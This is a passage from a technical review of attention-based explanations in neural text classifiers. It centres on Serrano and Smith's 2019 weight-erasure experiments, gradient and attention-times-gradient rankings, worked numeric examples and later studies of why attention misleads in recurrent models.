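In the earlier example, "a dreadful film", the attention weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. Erasing the weight on "dreadful" raises the other two to about 0.27 and 0.73. If the three vectors carry evidence of 0, 3 and 0 for the class "negative", the weighted average drops from 2.01 to 0, and the probability from 0.88 to 0.50. If the encoder has copied information about "dreadful" into the vector at "film", so that the evidence is 1, 3 and 3, the average drops only from 2.82 to 2.45, and the probability from 0.94 to 0.92.

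The division, called renormalising, keeps the weights adding up to 1. Without it, the blend c would shrink towards zero as more weights were erased. The classifier was not trained on vectors that small, so its output might change because the input was unfamiliar rather than because information was missing.

Renormalising also determines which erasures can have a large effect. When one vector hᵢ goes, the blend changes by

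c′ − c = αᵢ(c − hᵢ) / (1 − αᵢ)

The change depends on the weight and on how far the vector lies from the blend of the others. Removing a vector nearly identical to that blend can change very little, even if the vector had the largest weight in the text.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies the same operation to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The method zeroes the model's attention to one earlier reasoning step, renormalises, and repeats this for all the attention components in a layer. The result is approximate because it leaves out how deleting a step would change the vectors at later steps. In the 2019 classifiers, the attention layer under test feeds only the final classification, so the calculation is exact.

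### Four datasets and six designs

The datasets consist of one collection of questions sorted by topic and three collections of reviews, where the task is to predict the rating.

| Dataset | Task | Classes | Average words | Average sentences | Test texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | Topic of a question | 10 | 104 | 6.2 | 50,000 |
| IMDb | Rating of a film | 10 | 395 | 16.2 | 13,548 |
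| Amazon | Rating of a product | 5 | 73 | 4.3 | 650,000 |
| Yelp | Rating of a business | 5 | 125 | 7.0 | 50,000 |

Jain and Wallace had used IMDb reviews with only two classes, positive and negative. With ten ratings, a move from eight to nine counts as a changed decision, so one might expect decisions to change easily.

The models follow the two-layer design of Yang and colleagues, with attention over words and then over sentences. Serrano and Smith also built a version with a single attention layer over all the words of a text. In both versions they erased weights only in the last attention layer, so they ranked sentences in the two-layer models and words in the one-layer models. For an Amazon review, that means ranking about four sentences or about seventy words.

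They combined each of the two versions with a recurrent encoder, with a convolutional encoder that reaches at most two neighbours on either side, and with no encoder. Without an encoder, the embeddings go directly into the attention layer. Across four datasets, this made 24 models, 16 of them with an encoder.

Accuracy ranged from about 45 per cent on IMDb to about 75 per cent on Yahoo Answers. Removing the recurrent encoder lowered accuracy by between 1.5 and 6.4 percentage points, so the models without one were still usable classifiers.

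### Removing a single weight

Serrano and Smith first compared the item with the highest attention weight in a text with another item chosen at random. They erased each one separately and used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Jain and Wallace had applied to attention weights, to measure how much the output probabilities changed. In the great majority of texts, erasing the top item changed the output more. When the random item had the larger effect, the difference was usually tiny, and the two items mostly had similar attention weights.

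The results so far favour attention, but the size of the effect was much less predictable than its direction. Even when the top item's weight exceeded the random item's by 0.4, erasing the top item often changed the output hardly more than erasing the random one. The difference clearly grew only at larger gaps, where a single item held most of the attention.

They then counted decision flips. The table gives the results for the two-layer recurrent models, as percentages of the test texts.

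| Dataset | Only the top item flips the decision | Only the random item flips it | Both flip it | Neither flips it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDb | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

If attention ranks sentences correctly, the figures in the first column should be much larger than those in the second, which should be close to zero. The top sentence flipped the decision alone three to nine times as often as the random one. The ratio was lowest for Amazon, probably because its reviews have only about four sentences, so the random choice is often the sentence with the second-highest weight. In the one-layer recurrent models, the random item is one word among many, and that word flipped the decision alone in at most 0.5 per cent of texts.

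Serrano and Smith were more surprised that the models usually kept their decision without the most attended sentence, even though most texts had ten sentences or fewer. In 84 to 90 per cent of texts, neither erasure changed the decision. They suggested that this was because texts often repeat the relevant information. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

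Such redundancy makes the last column weak evidence against attention, because removing any single sentence would then leave the decision unchanged, however the sentences were ranked. To tell whether attention failed or the text was redundant, one has to remove several items and compare attention with other ways of choosing them.

Serrano and Smith erased attention weights and left the input text alone. In between 0.1 and 6 per cent of texts, depending on the model, erasing a random weight changed the decision when erasing the largest one did not. Kadem and Zheng, who cite the study as a reason to intervene on attention instead of just looking at it, make this sound more dramatic when they write that removing low-attention tokens (words or parts of words) sometimes caused "catastrophic failures". Erasing the largest weight changed the decision in 4.5 per cent of texts in the least sensitive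 of the 24 models and in 41.4 per cent in the most sensitive, so Grimsley and colleagues are wrong to describe the study as showing that the weights do not affect the output.

### Removing weights until the decision flips

The main experiment tests a whole ranking. It erases the top item, renormalises and reruns the classifier, then erases the next item as well, and so on until the predicted class changes. The result for each text is the fraction of items erased by then. A good ranking needs only a small fraction because the items that the decision depends on are at the top.

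Ideally, one would compare that fraction with the smallest set of items whose removal flips the decision. Finding this set can mean trying every combination of items, and their number doubles with each additional item. A review with 16 sentences has about 65,000 combinations, and one with 395 words has more than 10¹¹⁸. Serrano and Smith therefore compared attention with other rankings. If another ranking flips the decision with fewer erasures, the set chosen by attention weight is not the smallest. If none does, that set may be the smallest, or the other rankings may also require more erasures than necessary.

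Serrano and Smith used four rankings. The first was random, a baseline that any informative ranking should outperform. The second ordered items by their attention weights α, from largest to smallest, and the third by their gradients ∇α. The fourth used the product α∇α, called scaled attention, so an item needs both a large weight and a large gradient to come first.

The gradient is that of the probability of the predicted class. If x is the list of raw class scores, the function is

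d(x) = exp(maxᵢ xᵢ) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ)

Both gradient-based rankings place an item with a negative gradient near the bottom, since removing it would tend to make the model more confident.

*Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models* (2018) had already used gradients of attention. It introduced "attention saliency" for models that predict whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. Attention saliency is the absolute value of the gradient with respect to the score for a pair of words, before softmax turns the scores into weights. It therefore discards the gradient's sign, and it does not multiply the gradient by the attention weight. For a contradictory pair of sentences, it highlighted the pairing of "is playing" with "taking a nap", while the attention weights revealed little.

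An invented example shows how the rankings can differ. Suppose a review has four sentences, and the model calls it negative when the weighted average of the evidence is above zero. The gradients are then proportional to the evidence, so the evidence column also gives the gradient ranking.

| Sentence | Attention weight | Evidence for "negative" | Weight × evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
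| B | 0.30 | 3 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.15 | −3 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.05 | 4 | 0.20 |

The weighted average is 0.70, so the model predicts "negative". The attention ranking starts with sentence A, whose removal raises the average to 1.30 because A has almost no evidence either way. Removing B as well lowers the average to −1.25 and flips the decision after two erasures. The gradient ranking starts with D, which has the most evidence but so little weight that removing it lowers the average only to 0.53. The decision flips only when B is removed too. The product ranking starts with B, and removing B alone lowers the average to −0.29 and flips the decision.

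For the trained models with an encoder, attention usually beat the random order but often did much worse than both gradient-based rankings. In 10 of the 16 models, the gradient ranking needed fewer items than attention to flip the decision on more than half of the texts, and in some models on far more than half. In the other six, ties kept it from doing so on a majority of texts. In all 16 models, the texts on which the gradient ranking needed fewer items outnumbered those on which attention needed fewer by at least 1.6 to 1.

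Ranking by the product often required slightly fewer erasures than ranking by the gradient alone, so most of the improvement over attention came from the gradient.

Some texts kept their predicted class until only one item was left. Serrano and Smith then erased that item too and gave the classifier a vector of zeros, which a model assigns to some default class. If this was also the text's original class, the decision never changed, and they excluded the text. For the remaining texts, a fraction of 1 can mean that the model switched to its default class when it had no input. Such a flip doesn't show which items mattered, so the comparison between rankings is most informative for texts that flipped earlier.

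### The first item in each ranking

A simpler comparison in the paper's appendix separates the product from the gradient more clearly. Serrano and Smith repeated the single-weight test with the top item of each ranking. The table gives the percentage of texts in which erasing that item flipped the decision, averaged over the four datasets.

| Model | Top item by α | Top item by ∇α | Top item by α∇α |
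|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, recurrent encoder | 11 | 14 | 15 |
| Two layers, convolutional encoder | 14 | 18 | 21 |
| Two layers, no encoder | 32 | 37 | 43 |
| One layer, recurrent encoder | 10 | 9 | 14 |
| One layer, convolutional encoder | 11 | 15 | 26 |
| One layer, no encoder | 19 | 11 | 32 |

In all 24 models, erasing the item ranked first by attention weight times gradient flipped the decision more often than erasing the item with the highest attention weight. This is stronger evidence than a better result in the longer test, because when one erasure flips the decision, no ranking could have flipped it with fewer.

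Erasing the item with the steepest gradient flipped the decision more often than erasing the item with the most attention in 14 models, and less often in 10. (Serrano and Smith write that the gradient ranking did worse in 14, but their percentages show the reverse.) The gradient ranking did worst in the one-layer models without an encoder, where erasing its top item flipped 11 per cent of decisions, compared with 19 per cent for attention. This ranking is computed without the attention weights. Among hundreds of words, the one with the steepest gradient may therefore contribute so little to the blend, like sentence D in the example, that erasing it changes very little.

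In the one-layer recurrent models, ranking by gradient did slightly worse than ranking by attention on the first item erased, but it flipped decisions after fewer erasures overall. Its advantage in these models must come from texts that need several erasures.

In the table, erasing the weight of the top-ranked sentence in the two-layer recurrent models flipped 11 per cent of decisions when sentences were ranked by attention, and only 15 per cent under the best of the three rankings. The earlier single-weight test therefore changed few decisions mostly because these models are robust to losing one sentence, and only in small part because the wrong sentence was ranked first.

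### Whether the count of items is fair to attention

Counting erased items could exaggerate the difference between the rankings. Suppose attention and the gradient agree about the few items in a review with large attention weights and disagree only about the order of several hundred words with weights close to zero. The gradient ranking might then flip the decision after 200 fewer erasures. Someone reading the heat map would not consider this a flaw in attention, because such small weights look the same on the page and do not seem to rank the words.

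Serrano and Smith answer this objection with a second measure, the share of the original attention that had been erased by the time the decision flipped. If the rankings differed only among the tiny weights, this share would be nearly the same for all of them. In most models, it was lower when items were ranked by gradient or by the attention-gradient product than when they were ranked by attention, typically by about 0.25 or more. Erasing items in either gradient-based order therefore skipped some with substantial weight and removed lighter ones, yet often flipped the decision sooner.

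Part of the 0.25 gap is arithmetic. The attention ranking erases the heaviest items first, so for any number of erasures it removes more attention than any other order could. The measure is therefore a poor way to decide which ranking is better, but it does show that the rankings also disagree about the items that stand out in a heat map.

### Decisions that flip late

Under every ranking, many models kept their decision until Serrano and Smith had erased a large fraction of the items. For some models, the decision on the median text changed only when all or nearly all the items had been erased. Grimsley and colleagues point out that in some cases more than 90 per cent of the weights could be erased without affecting the prediction.

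Serrano and Smith had least expected this result from the one-layer models. The few words with large weights are erased within a few steps, so a decision that survives those steps rests on words that a heat map would show as almost blank. They concluded that in many cases the heavily weighted items were not the reason for the decision. They also doubted that anyone could use an explanation of hundreds of words, even if it were the smallest set that flips the decision.

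The conclusion about reasons goes somewhat further than the test allows. Once the erased items account for 99 per cent of the attention, renormalising multiplies each remaining weight by 100, so vectors that contributed almost nothing to the original blend make up all of the new one. If those vectors repeat the information in the erased ones, the decision stays the same, even though the erased vectors may have supplied nearly all the evidence in the model's original calculation. Late flips therefore show that the heavily weighted items were not necessary for the decision, but not that they contributed little to it.

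A recurrent encoder could produce this kind of repetition. Serrano and Smith suspected that the recurrent encoder in their classifiers spread the signal from a few informative words across many vectors, and they tested this using the other encoders.

The comparison supports them. One-layer models with a convolutional encoder, which passes information only between close neighbours, needed a much smaller fraction of items erased to flip their predictions than recurrent ones did. The difference was weaker between the two-layer models, which makes sense because two neighbours on either side already cover much of a text with six or seven sentences. Without an encoder, the fraction fell sharply. In the one-layer Amazon model without an encoder, between 0.5 and 12.4 per cent of texts needed more than half of their words erased, depending on the ranking.

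The models in this comparison differ in more than how far information travels, because training adapts every part of a model to the encoder it has. Erasing words at random also flipped decisions more easily in models without an encoder, especially on Amazon, which suggests that their decisions were more fragile in general. Several later studies tried to isolate the effect of contextualisation in recurrent classifiers.

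Attention also did better in the models without an encoder, where it ranked items about as well as the gradient, or better, although the product of the two was still often more efficient than either. Jain and Wallace, using different methods, had found a similar contrast between averaging and recurrent models. Together, the two studies make it likely that much of the trouble with attention comes from what the encoder does before the attention layer. But Serrano and Smith measured the importance of the vectors after the encoder had mixed information between them, and attention in models with an encoder fell short by that standard as well.

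### A rival ranking, not a finished method

Serrano and Smith introduced the gradient and product rankings to expose cases in which attention fails, and said explicitly that neither was a gold standard. They considered the gold standard to be the smallest set of weights whose removal changes the decision, which none of their rankings was sure to find. They left developing better rankings to future work.

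Serrano and Smith's argument did not require the other rankings to be good explanations. To prove that attention missed a smaller set of weights, they only had to find one, by any method. Supporting the product of attention weights and their gradients as a method in its own right would take stronger evidence, since a ranking can beat attention and still be far from the best.

The test also favors the gradient-based rankings over the ranking by attention weights alone, which are a by-product of the model's calculation. The gradient-based scores depend on how the predicted class's probability responds to small changes in the attention weights, and the test measures how the predicted class responds to large changes in the same weights. This does not weaken the case against attention, but it leaves open how attention weights multiplied by their gradients would do in a test that removes words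 from the text.

Other researchers soon adopted the product as an explanation method. In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) took α, ∇α and α∇α from Serrano and Smith as three measures of importance and described the product as attention scaled by its gradient. They wrote that the 2019 study had shown that rankings of this kind predict the importance of words better than attention does, although it had measured only the importance of vectors. In their own experiments, they tested the three measures by deleting words from the input, which Serrano and Smith had deliberately avoided.

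### Limits of the study

Serrano and Smith wrote that perhaps the most important limit of their study was that it tested only text classification. With five or ten classes, a changed decision usually means that something significant has happened. A language model or translation system chooses each word from a very large vocabulary, so almost any disturbance might change the word it chooses. A decision flip would then not separate important inputs from trivial ones, and researchers would need another threshold for a meaningful change in the output.

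Their definition of importance is also narrow, because it concerns only the class that the model predicts. A sentence that pushes a review's rating towards three stars may strongly affect the probabilities and still count as unimportant if the model still predicts four. One could argue that high attention should mark whatever pushes the model strongly towards any class. Testing this would require comparing an item's influence across several classes, and checking whether the final decision flips would not be enough.

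All 24 models used additive attention, and Serrano and Smith examined only the last attention layer. They did not test scaled dot-product attention, multi-head attention (which uses several sets of weights in parallel), or self-attention (which produces a new vector for each position instead of a single vector for the whole text). They warned that these variants, and the lower layers of large models, might behave differently.

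Transformers combine all of these features. In 2024, Serrano described the results of later research on transformers as similarly mixed. Serrano also saw the large number of attention components as an obstacle, since it is unclear which of them should count as the explanation. Much of the research has therefore looked for broad patterns in the weights and has seldom traced a particular output to a particular set of weights.

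## What the product of attention and gradient measures

An attention weight multiplied by its gradient estimates how much of the output would be lost if the corresponding vector's share were removed from the attention layer's weighted sum. Serrano and Smith used the product only to rank items, but this more exact meaning follows from the layer's arithmetic. The same arithmetic explains why the product did well at flipping decisions and where it is misleading.

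### An estimate of each vector's contribution

The attention layer passes on the blend c = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ. Let g be the gradient of the output y with respect to c, a vector that records how fast y changes with each entry of c. Raising the weight αᵢ by a small amount δ adds δhᵢ to the blend, which changes the output by about δ(g · hᵢ). The attention gradient is therefore

∇αᵢ = g · hᵢ

*Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) derives the same formula in explaining how attention layers learn, because training needs these gradients too. Multiplying by the weight gives

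αᵢ∇αᵢ = g · (αᵢhᵢ)

The term αᵢhᵢ is what vector i adds to the blend. If this term is removed and nothing else changes, the output falls by about g · (αᵢhᵢ), which equals the attention weight times its gradient. This is a first-order estimate, so it assumes the output keeps changing at its current rate as the term is removed.

The estimate is exact if the output is linear, so that y = θ · c + b, where the constant b is the bias. The gradient g is then always θ, and ∇αᵢ equals sᵢ = θ · hᵢ, the evidence that vector i carries. The products add up to

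Σᵢ αᵢ∇αᵢ = y − b

The products divide the whole output, apart from the bias b, among the vectors. In their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call this property completeness, meaning that the scores sum to the difference between the model's output and its output for a reference input. Here the reference is an empty blend, c = 0, for which the output is b. Attention weights, by contrast, sum to 1 whatever the output is.

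The product of attention and gradient is a version of an older method, gradient × input, which multiplies each input by the gradient of the output with respect to that input. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, described gradient × input as a first-order approximation of the effect of setting an input to zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that this approximation is exact in a linear model.

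Applying gradient × input to the attention layer gives the same score whether the inputs are the weights or the vectors hᵢ. If the inputs are the weights, the score is αᵢ∇αᵢ, which equals αᵢ(g · hᵢ). If the inputs are the vectors and the weights stay fixed, the gradient with respect to hᵢ is αᵢg, and its dot product with hᵢ is also αᵢ(g · hᵢ). Jain and Wallace also kept the weights fixed when they computed gradients for words, but they used absolute values, which do not show whether a word supports or opposes the prediction.

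Unlike an attention weight, the product can be negative, so it can distinguish a word that supports the prediction from one that opposes it. An attention map highlights both in the same colour. The product also depends on the class being explained, because the gradient g differs between classes even though the attention weights do not. With two classes, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so switching the class changes the sign of every product.

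### Which word flips the decision

Suppose a review consists of the words "film", "enjoyable", "overlong" and "masterpiece". The output is linear with a bias of zero, and the model classifies the review as positive if the output is above 0. The table gives the output after deleting each word's share of the blend, and the output after removing the word and renormalising the other weights, as Serrano and Smith did.

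| Word | α | ∇α | α∇α | Output after deletion | Output after renormalised removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 1.10 |
| enjoyable | 0.30 | 2 | 0.60 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| overlong | 0.08 | −3 | −0.24 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| masterpiece | 0.02 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

The products sum to the original output, 0.56. "Film" has the largest attention weight but provides almost no evidence, while "masterpiece" has the largest gradient but almost no attention weight. "Enjoyable" has the largest product, and it is the only word whose removal flips the decision.

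In a model of this kind, removing words in descending order of their products flips the decision with the fewest possible removals. After any removal, the output is the sum of the remaining products divided by the remaining attention weight. That weight is positive, so dividing by it doesn't change the sign. The decision therefore flips once the removed products add up to more than the original output, which happens soonest when the largest products are removed first.

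If the output includes a bias b, the best order is that of αᵢ(sᵢ + b), because the weights sum to 1 and so adding b to the output is the same as adding b to the evidence of every vector. With more than two classes, the same reasoning applies to the gap between the predicted class and any one rival. The best order may differ between rivals, but sorting the words once for each rival and keeping the shortest result gives the smallest set of words whose removal changes the decision.

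This applies to Serrano and Smith's classifiers, because their last layer is linear and followed only by a softmax. Finding the smallest set, which they treated as a gold standard that would take too much computation, would take nine sorts for a model with ten classes. Their product ranking used the gradient of the predicted class's probability, which combines all the other classes into one number and ignores the bias. It therefore only approximates the best order, which fits their finding that it usually needed fewer erasures than attention but did not always beat the gradient alone.

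### Deletion and renormalised removal

The product for "film" is positive, so it counts the word as support for the positive class. Yet removing "film" and renormalising raises the output from 0.56 to 1.10. For a linear output, renormalised removal of vector i changes the output by

−[αᵢ / (1 − αᵢ)] × (∇αᵢ − Σⱼ αⱼ∇αⱼ)

The term in round brackets is the word's evidence minus the weighted average for the whole text. For "film" it is 0.2 − 0.56 = −0.36, and multiplying by −0.6/0.4 gives an increase of 0.54. Removing any word whose evidence is positive but below the average also raises the output. The word contributes to the output, but its weight moves to words whose evidence is higher on average.

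Deleting a vector puts nothing in its place, while removing it and renormalising the weights has the same effect as replacing it with the blend of all the other vectors and keeping the weight αᵢ. The product estimates the effect of deletion, which leaves a shrunken blend whose weights sum to less than one. Serrano and Smith renormalised to avoid this unfamiliar case. The shrunken blend does no harm in a linear model, but a classifier with further layers may respond to it in ways that have little to do with the missing word.

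Deleting "film" still lowers the sum of the remaining products from 0.56 to 0.44, so the decision is closer to flipping if other words are also deleted. The output rises only because the remaining weight, 0.4, is so small. A positive product is therefore a better guide to how a word contributes when several are deleted in sequence than to the effect of deleting that word alone. Later studies measured how often the sign is wrong in trained models.

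The comparison with the average also appears in ordinary training. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) and Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, both derive the gradient with respect to the score eᵢ, the number that goes into the softmax. In the notation used here it is

∂y/∂eᵢ = αᵢ(∇αᵢ − Σⱼ αⱼ∇αⱼ)

This is a centred version of the product. Raising one score raises that vector's weight and lowers all the others, so the effect depends on whether the vector carries more evidence than the rest. For a linear output, dividing the centred product by 1 − αᵢ gives exactly how much the output drops when the vector is removed and the remaining weights are renormalised. The "attention saliency" of 2018 was the absolute value of the centred product, which may rank words quite differently from α∇α. In the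 example, "enjoyable" has the largest centred product in absolute value (0.43), and "overlong" (−0.28) ranks above "film" (−0.22).

Centred products always sum to zero, so they no longer account for the output. They show only which vectors pull it above or below its average level.

### Same predictions, different products

The product can also change when the model's predictions and attention weights stay the same. If we add the same vector u to every hᵢ, the blend becomes c + u, because the weights sum to 1. Lowering the bias by θ · u then restores the original output for every text. The attention weights can also stay the same. In dot-product attention, u adds the same amount to every score, which doesn't change the softmax output. In additive attention, a constant inside the tanh can cancel the change. But each attention gradient increases by θ · u, and each product by αᵢ(θ · u).

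If θ · u is 2, the gradients in the example become 2.2, 4, −1 and 6, and the bias becomes −2. The products are now 1.32 for "film", 1.20 for "enjoyable", −0.08 for "overlong" and 0.12 for "masterpiece". The product ranks "film" first, but removing "film" still raises the output to 1.10, and "enjoyable" is still the only single word whose removal flips the decision. With a larger shift, the product ranking matches the attention ranking. The gradient ranking never changes, because every gradient moves by the same amount.

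*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated the general problem with two networks and images of handwritten digits. One network took pixel values from 0 to 1. The other took the same images shifted to values from −1 to 0, and the bias in its first layer was adjusted to cancel the shift. The two networks had identical weights, predictions and gradients, but gradient × input produced different heat maps for them. When the shift was a pattern of checkered boxes instead, the boxes appeared in the heat map, although they had no effect on the network's predictions.

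Sarpong and Commey list implementation invariance among the standard requirements. Under this requirement, models that compute the same function should receive the same explanations, but the product of attention and gradient can differ between such models. A trained model has one particular bias, so its products are well defined, but part of their ranking may reflect where training happened to put that constant.

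Shrikumar and colleagues had already proposed a remedy for inputs that always sum to the same number, which is to subtract the average coefficient from every coefficient and adjust the bias to compensate. They were considering DNA sequences, where exactly one of four inputs at each position is 1 and the others are 0, but attention weights also have a constant sum. For an attention layer with a linear output, the remedy replaces sᵢ with sᵢ minus the plain average of the evidence. Subtracting the attention-weighted average also works, and gives the centred product. Adding the bias to the evidence works too, and gives αᵢ(sᵢ + b). Ranking by this product gives the best order for flipping a two-class decision.

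All three corrections still work after the shift, and "enjoyable" ranks first under each. The score for "film" varies, from −0.36 with the plain average to −0.22 with the weighted average and 0.12 with the bias added. Each correction compares the word with a different reference, and no calculation can determine which comparison someone has in mind. The version with the bias is best suited to finding what keeps a decision from flipping, because it follows from the condition for a flip.

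### Curved and saturated outputs

Most classifiers report probabilities, which are not linear functions of the blend. Suppose two vectors contribute 5 and 1 to a raw score of 6, which a two-class model converts into a probability of 0.998. The slope of the probability curve there is about 0.0025, so the products are about 0.012 and 0.0025. Deleting the larger contribution lowers the probability to 0.73, a loss about 22 times the 0.012 estimated by its product. The products still rank the two vectors correctly, because the small slope shrinks both by the same factor. Comparing products between texts would be misleading, because they are smallest where the model is most confident.

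With more classes, the order can be wrong as well. If class k has probability pₖ and vector i carries evidence sᵢₖ for it, the attention gradient for the predicted class m is

∇αᵢ = pₘ(sᵢₘ − Σₖ pₖsᵢₖ)

The product weights evidence against a rival class by that class's current probability. Suppose a model gives a question raw scores of 2 for sport, 1 for politics and −3 for science, so it predicts sport with probability 0.73. One sentence lowers the politics score by 0.5, and another lowers the science score by 6. Because science has a probability of only 0.005, the product is about 0.02 for the sentence against science, compared with 0.10 for the sentence against politics. Yet deleting the sentence against politics only reduces the probability of sport to 0.62, while deleting the one against science raises the science score to 3 and changes the prediction to science.

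Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the raw score, before the model converts it into a probability. This makes the product exact again if the last layer is linear. But a vector that raises every class's score equally still receives credit, even though it doesn't change the probabilities, so they first subtract the average over the classes.

The product can fail in other ways when a model has further nonlinear layers after attention. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give the example of an output that rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, and then stays flat. If both inputs are 1, both gradients are zero, and so is gradient × input. They also describe a unit that stays at zero until its input exceeds 10. As the input passes 10, its gradient × input score jumps from zero to slightly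 more than 10, and the bias gets a score of −10, although the output has barely moved. Integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a reference to the actual input, avoid both errors but take more computation. Researchers later applied them to attention weights.

### Redundant evidence

In the flat example, removing either input alone also changes nothing, since the other keeps the output at its maximum. Removing both lowers the output by 1. No pair of scores can match all three removals, because each score would have to be 0 to match removing that input alone, but the two would have to sum to 1 to match removing both. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* makes this point about every method that assigns a single number to each input.

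Renormalising creates a similar difficulty even when the output is linear. Edin and colleagues consider three positions with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and almost 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two leaves the output at 1, because its weight moves to the other, which has the same value. Removing both lowers the output to 0. The centred products for these two positions are close to zero, so they give almost no credit to either. The plain products are 0.5 and 0.5, which divides the credit sensibly. Ignoring renormalising gave the plain product the wrong sign for "film", but it is an advantage here.

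Edin and colleagues compare this to a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner. Stopping either one would not have saved the prisoner, so testing one soldier at a time would find neither responsible. They looked for this kind of redundancy in large language models, among the one per cent of attention weights with the largest values of α∇α. They found it in every input, between 65 and 1,200 times on average, depending on the model and the dataset. The counts depend on their cutoffs for a significant weight and for similar evidence, but removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each separately. In their view, the joint effect is not always the right one to estimate. If a change to the input would affect only one of the redundant positions, the small individual effect is correct.

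### Attention, gradients and LIME in one model

In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) derived formulas for several kinds of explanation of the same model. The model is a simplified transformer classifier with one attention layer and a linear output. The layer has several heads, each with its own set of weights, and the model averages their outputs. The model has no encoder, so each word's vector depends only on that word and its position.

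They compared attention with gradient-based methods and with LIME. To explain a prediction, LIME replaces random selections of words with a placeholder, records the outputs, and fits a linear model to the results. Each word's score is its coefficient in that linear model. For a single head, the formulas in the notation used here are as follows.

| Explanation | Score for word i |
|---|---|
| Attention | αᵢ |
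| Gradient × input, for the word's embedding | αᵢsᵢ + αᵢeᵢ(sᵢ − Σⱼ αⱼsⱼ) |
| LIME, approximately | 1.5 × (αᵢsᵢ − αᵢ\*sᵢ\*) |

The starred terms are the weight and evidence of the placeholder at the same position. Because the output is linear, αᵢsᵢ equals α∇α, and it appears in both methods that account for the output layer. Lopardo and colleagues consider this an advantage over attention. If a word's evidence is zero, the later part of the model discards the word, and αᵢsᵢ is zero however large the attention weight.

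Gradient × input differs from the product α∇α because changing a word's embedding changes its attention weight as well as its vector. This adds a second term, the centred product multiplied by the word's attention score. If "film" had an attention score of 1, its gradient × input would be 0.12 − 0.22, or about −0.10. The method would then count the word as opposing the output, although deleting the word's share of the blend lowers the output. Holding the weights fixed removes the second term and leaves α∇α.

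LIME subtracts what the placeholder would contribute, so a word that resembles the placeholder in weight and evidence scores close to zero. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that users should choose the placeholder carefully. Their formula contains no comparison with the average because they assume a long text that fills only a small part of the model's input window. Padding then receives most of the attention, and replacing a few words hardly alters the remaining weights. In a short text without padding, renormalising would matter again. They also assume that no word occurs twice, but the formula still closely matched LIME's scores on a film review in which only 71 of the 99 words and word fragments were distinct.

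In one review that Lopardo and colleagues examined, attention scored "popular" highest, unlike all the other methods. Every method marked "questionable" as important, but only LIME and gradient × input showed that some words counted against the prediction. Lopardo and colleagues also trained a six-layer classifier and compared LIME with the average attention in the first layer on a single negative review. The correlation was −0.42, but it was 0.67 when they ignored the signs of LIME's scores. Attention had roughly identified the influential words without showing whether they counted for or against the prediction. One review is little evidence about deeper models, and the formulas Lopardo and colleagues derived do not apply to such models.

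Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradient- and perturbation-based methods offer more insight than attention weights alone. The algebra of their one-layer model supports this, since a word's contribution is αᵢsᵢ and the attention weight αᵢ is only one of the two factors. The result depends on the model having no encoder, so that a score for a vector is also a score for a word.

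## 2019 to 2021: why attention fails in recurrent classifiers, and attempts to repair it

When a recurrent encoder comes before the attention layer, an attention weight is a poor guide to how much the word at that position mattered. Comparisons of encoders in 2019 suggested that contextualisation was the cause. Over the next two years, several groups measured what happens inside these classifiers and trained new ones whose attention weights were meant to be more informative.

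### Evidence at every position

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, measured how far the signal spreads. For each position, they computed the probability the model would give if that position's vector received all the attention. If a model relies on a few words, the other positions should give probabilities near 0.5. In the example they plotted, most positions, including those of neutral words, gave almost the same probability as the whole sentence. Over the correctly classified texts in AG News, the average was 0.89.

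This explains why shuffling the weights often changed the predictions so little, since a weighted average of nearly equal evidence hardly depends on the weights. Tutek and Šnajder blame the training objective, which measures only whether the model predicts the right class and doesn't require the encoder to preserve each word's information at its own position.

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, described the same problem geometrically. They measured how closely the encoder's vectors point in one direction, using a quantity called conicity:

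conicity = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(hᵢ, h̄)

Here h̄ is the unweighted average of the vectors h₁ to hₙ, and the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In ordinary recurrent models, conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across the datasets. On IMDb it was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for vectors pointing in random directions. When all the vectors lie in a narrow cone, every weighted average of them does too, so very different attention weights can produce similar averages.

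Conicity is a less direct measure than Tutek and Šnajder's probabilities because it includes similarities that the output layer may ignore. Adding the same large vector to every hᵢ would push conicity towards 1, but with an adjusted bias, shuffling the attention weights would affect the model's predictions exactly as before. The diabetes dataset has a higher conicity than Yelp (0.61 compared with 0.53), although predictions on it depend heavily on a few words. Tutek and Šnajder left the dataset out of their results because every change they made to its attention weights reduced F1 to 0.

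### Tasks with one text and tasks with two

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) argued in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* that attention fails as an explanation mainly when the input is a single text. In that case, the weights depend only on the vectors they multiply, so the attention layer resembles a gating unit, which scales each part of a signal by a number computed from the signal itself. In translation or question answering, the layer doesn't resemble a gate in this way because the weights also depend on the unfinished translation or the question.

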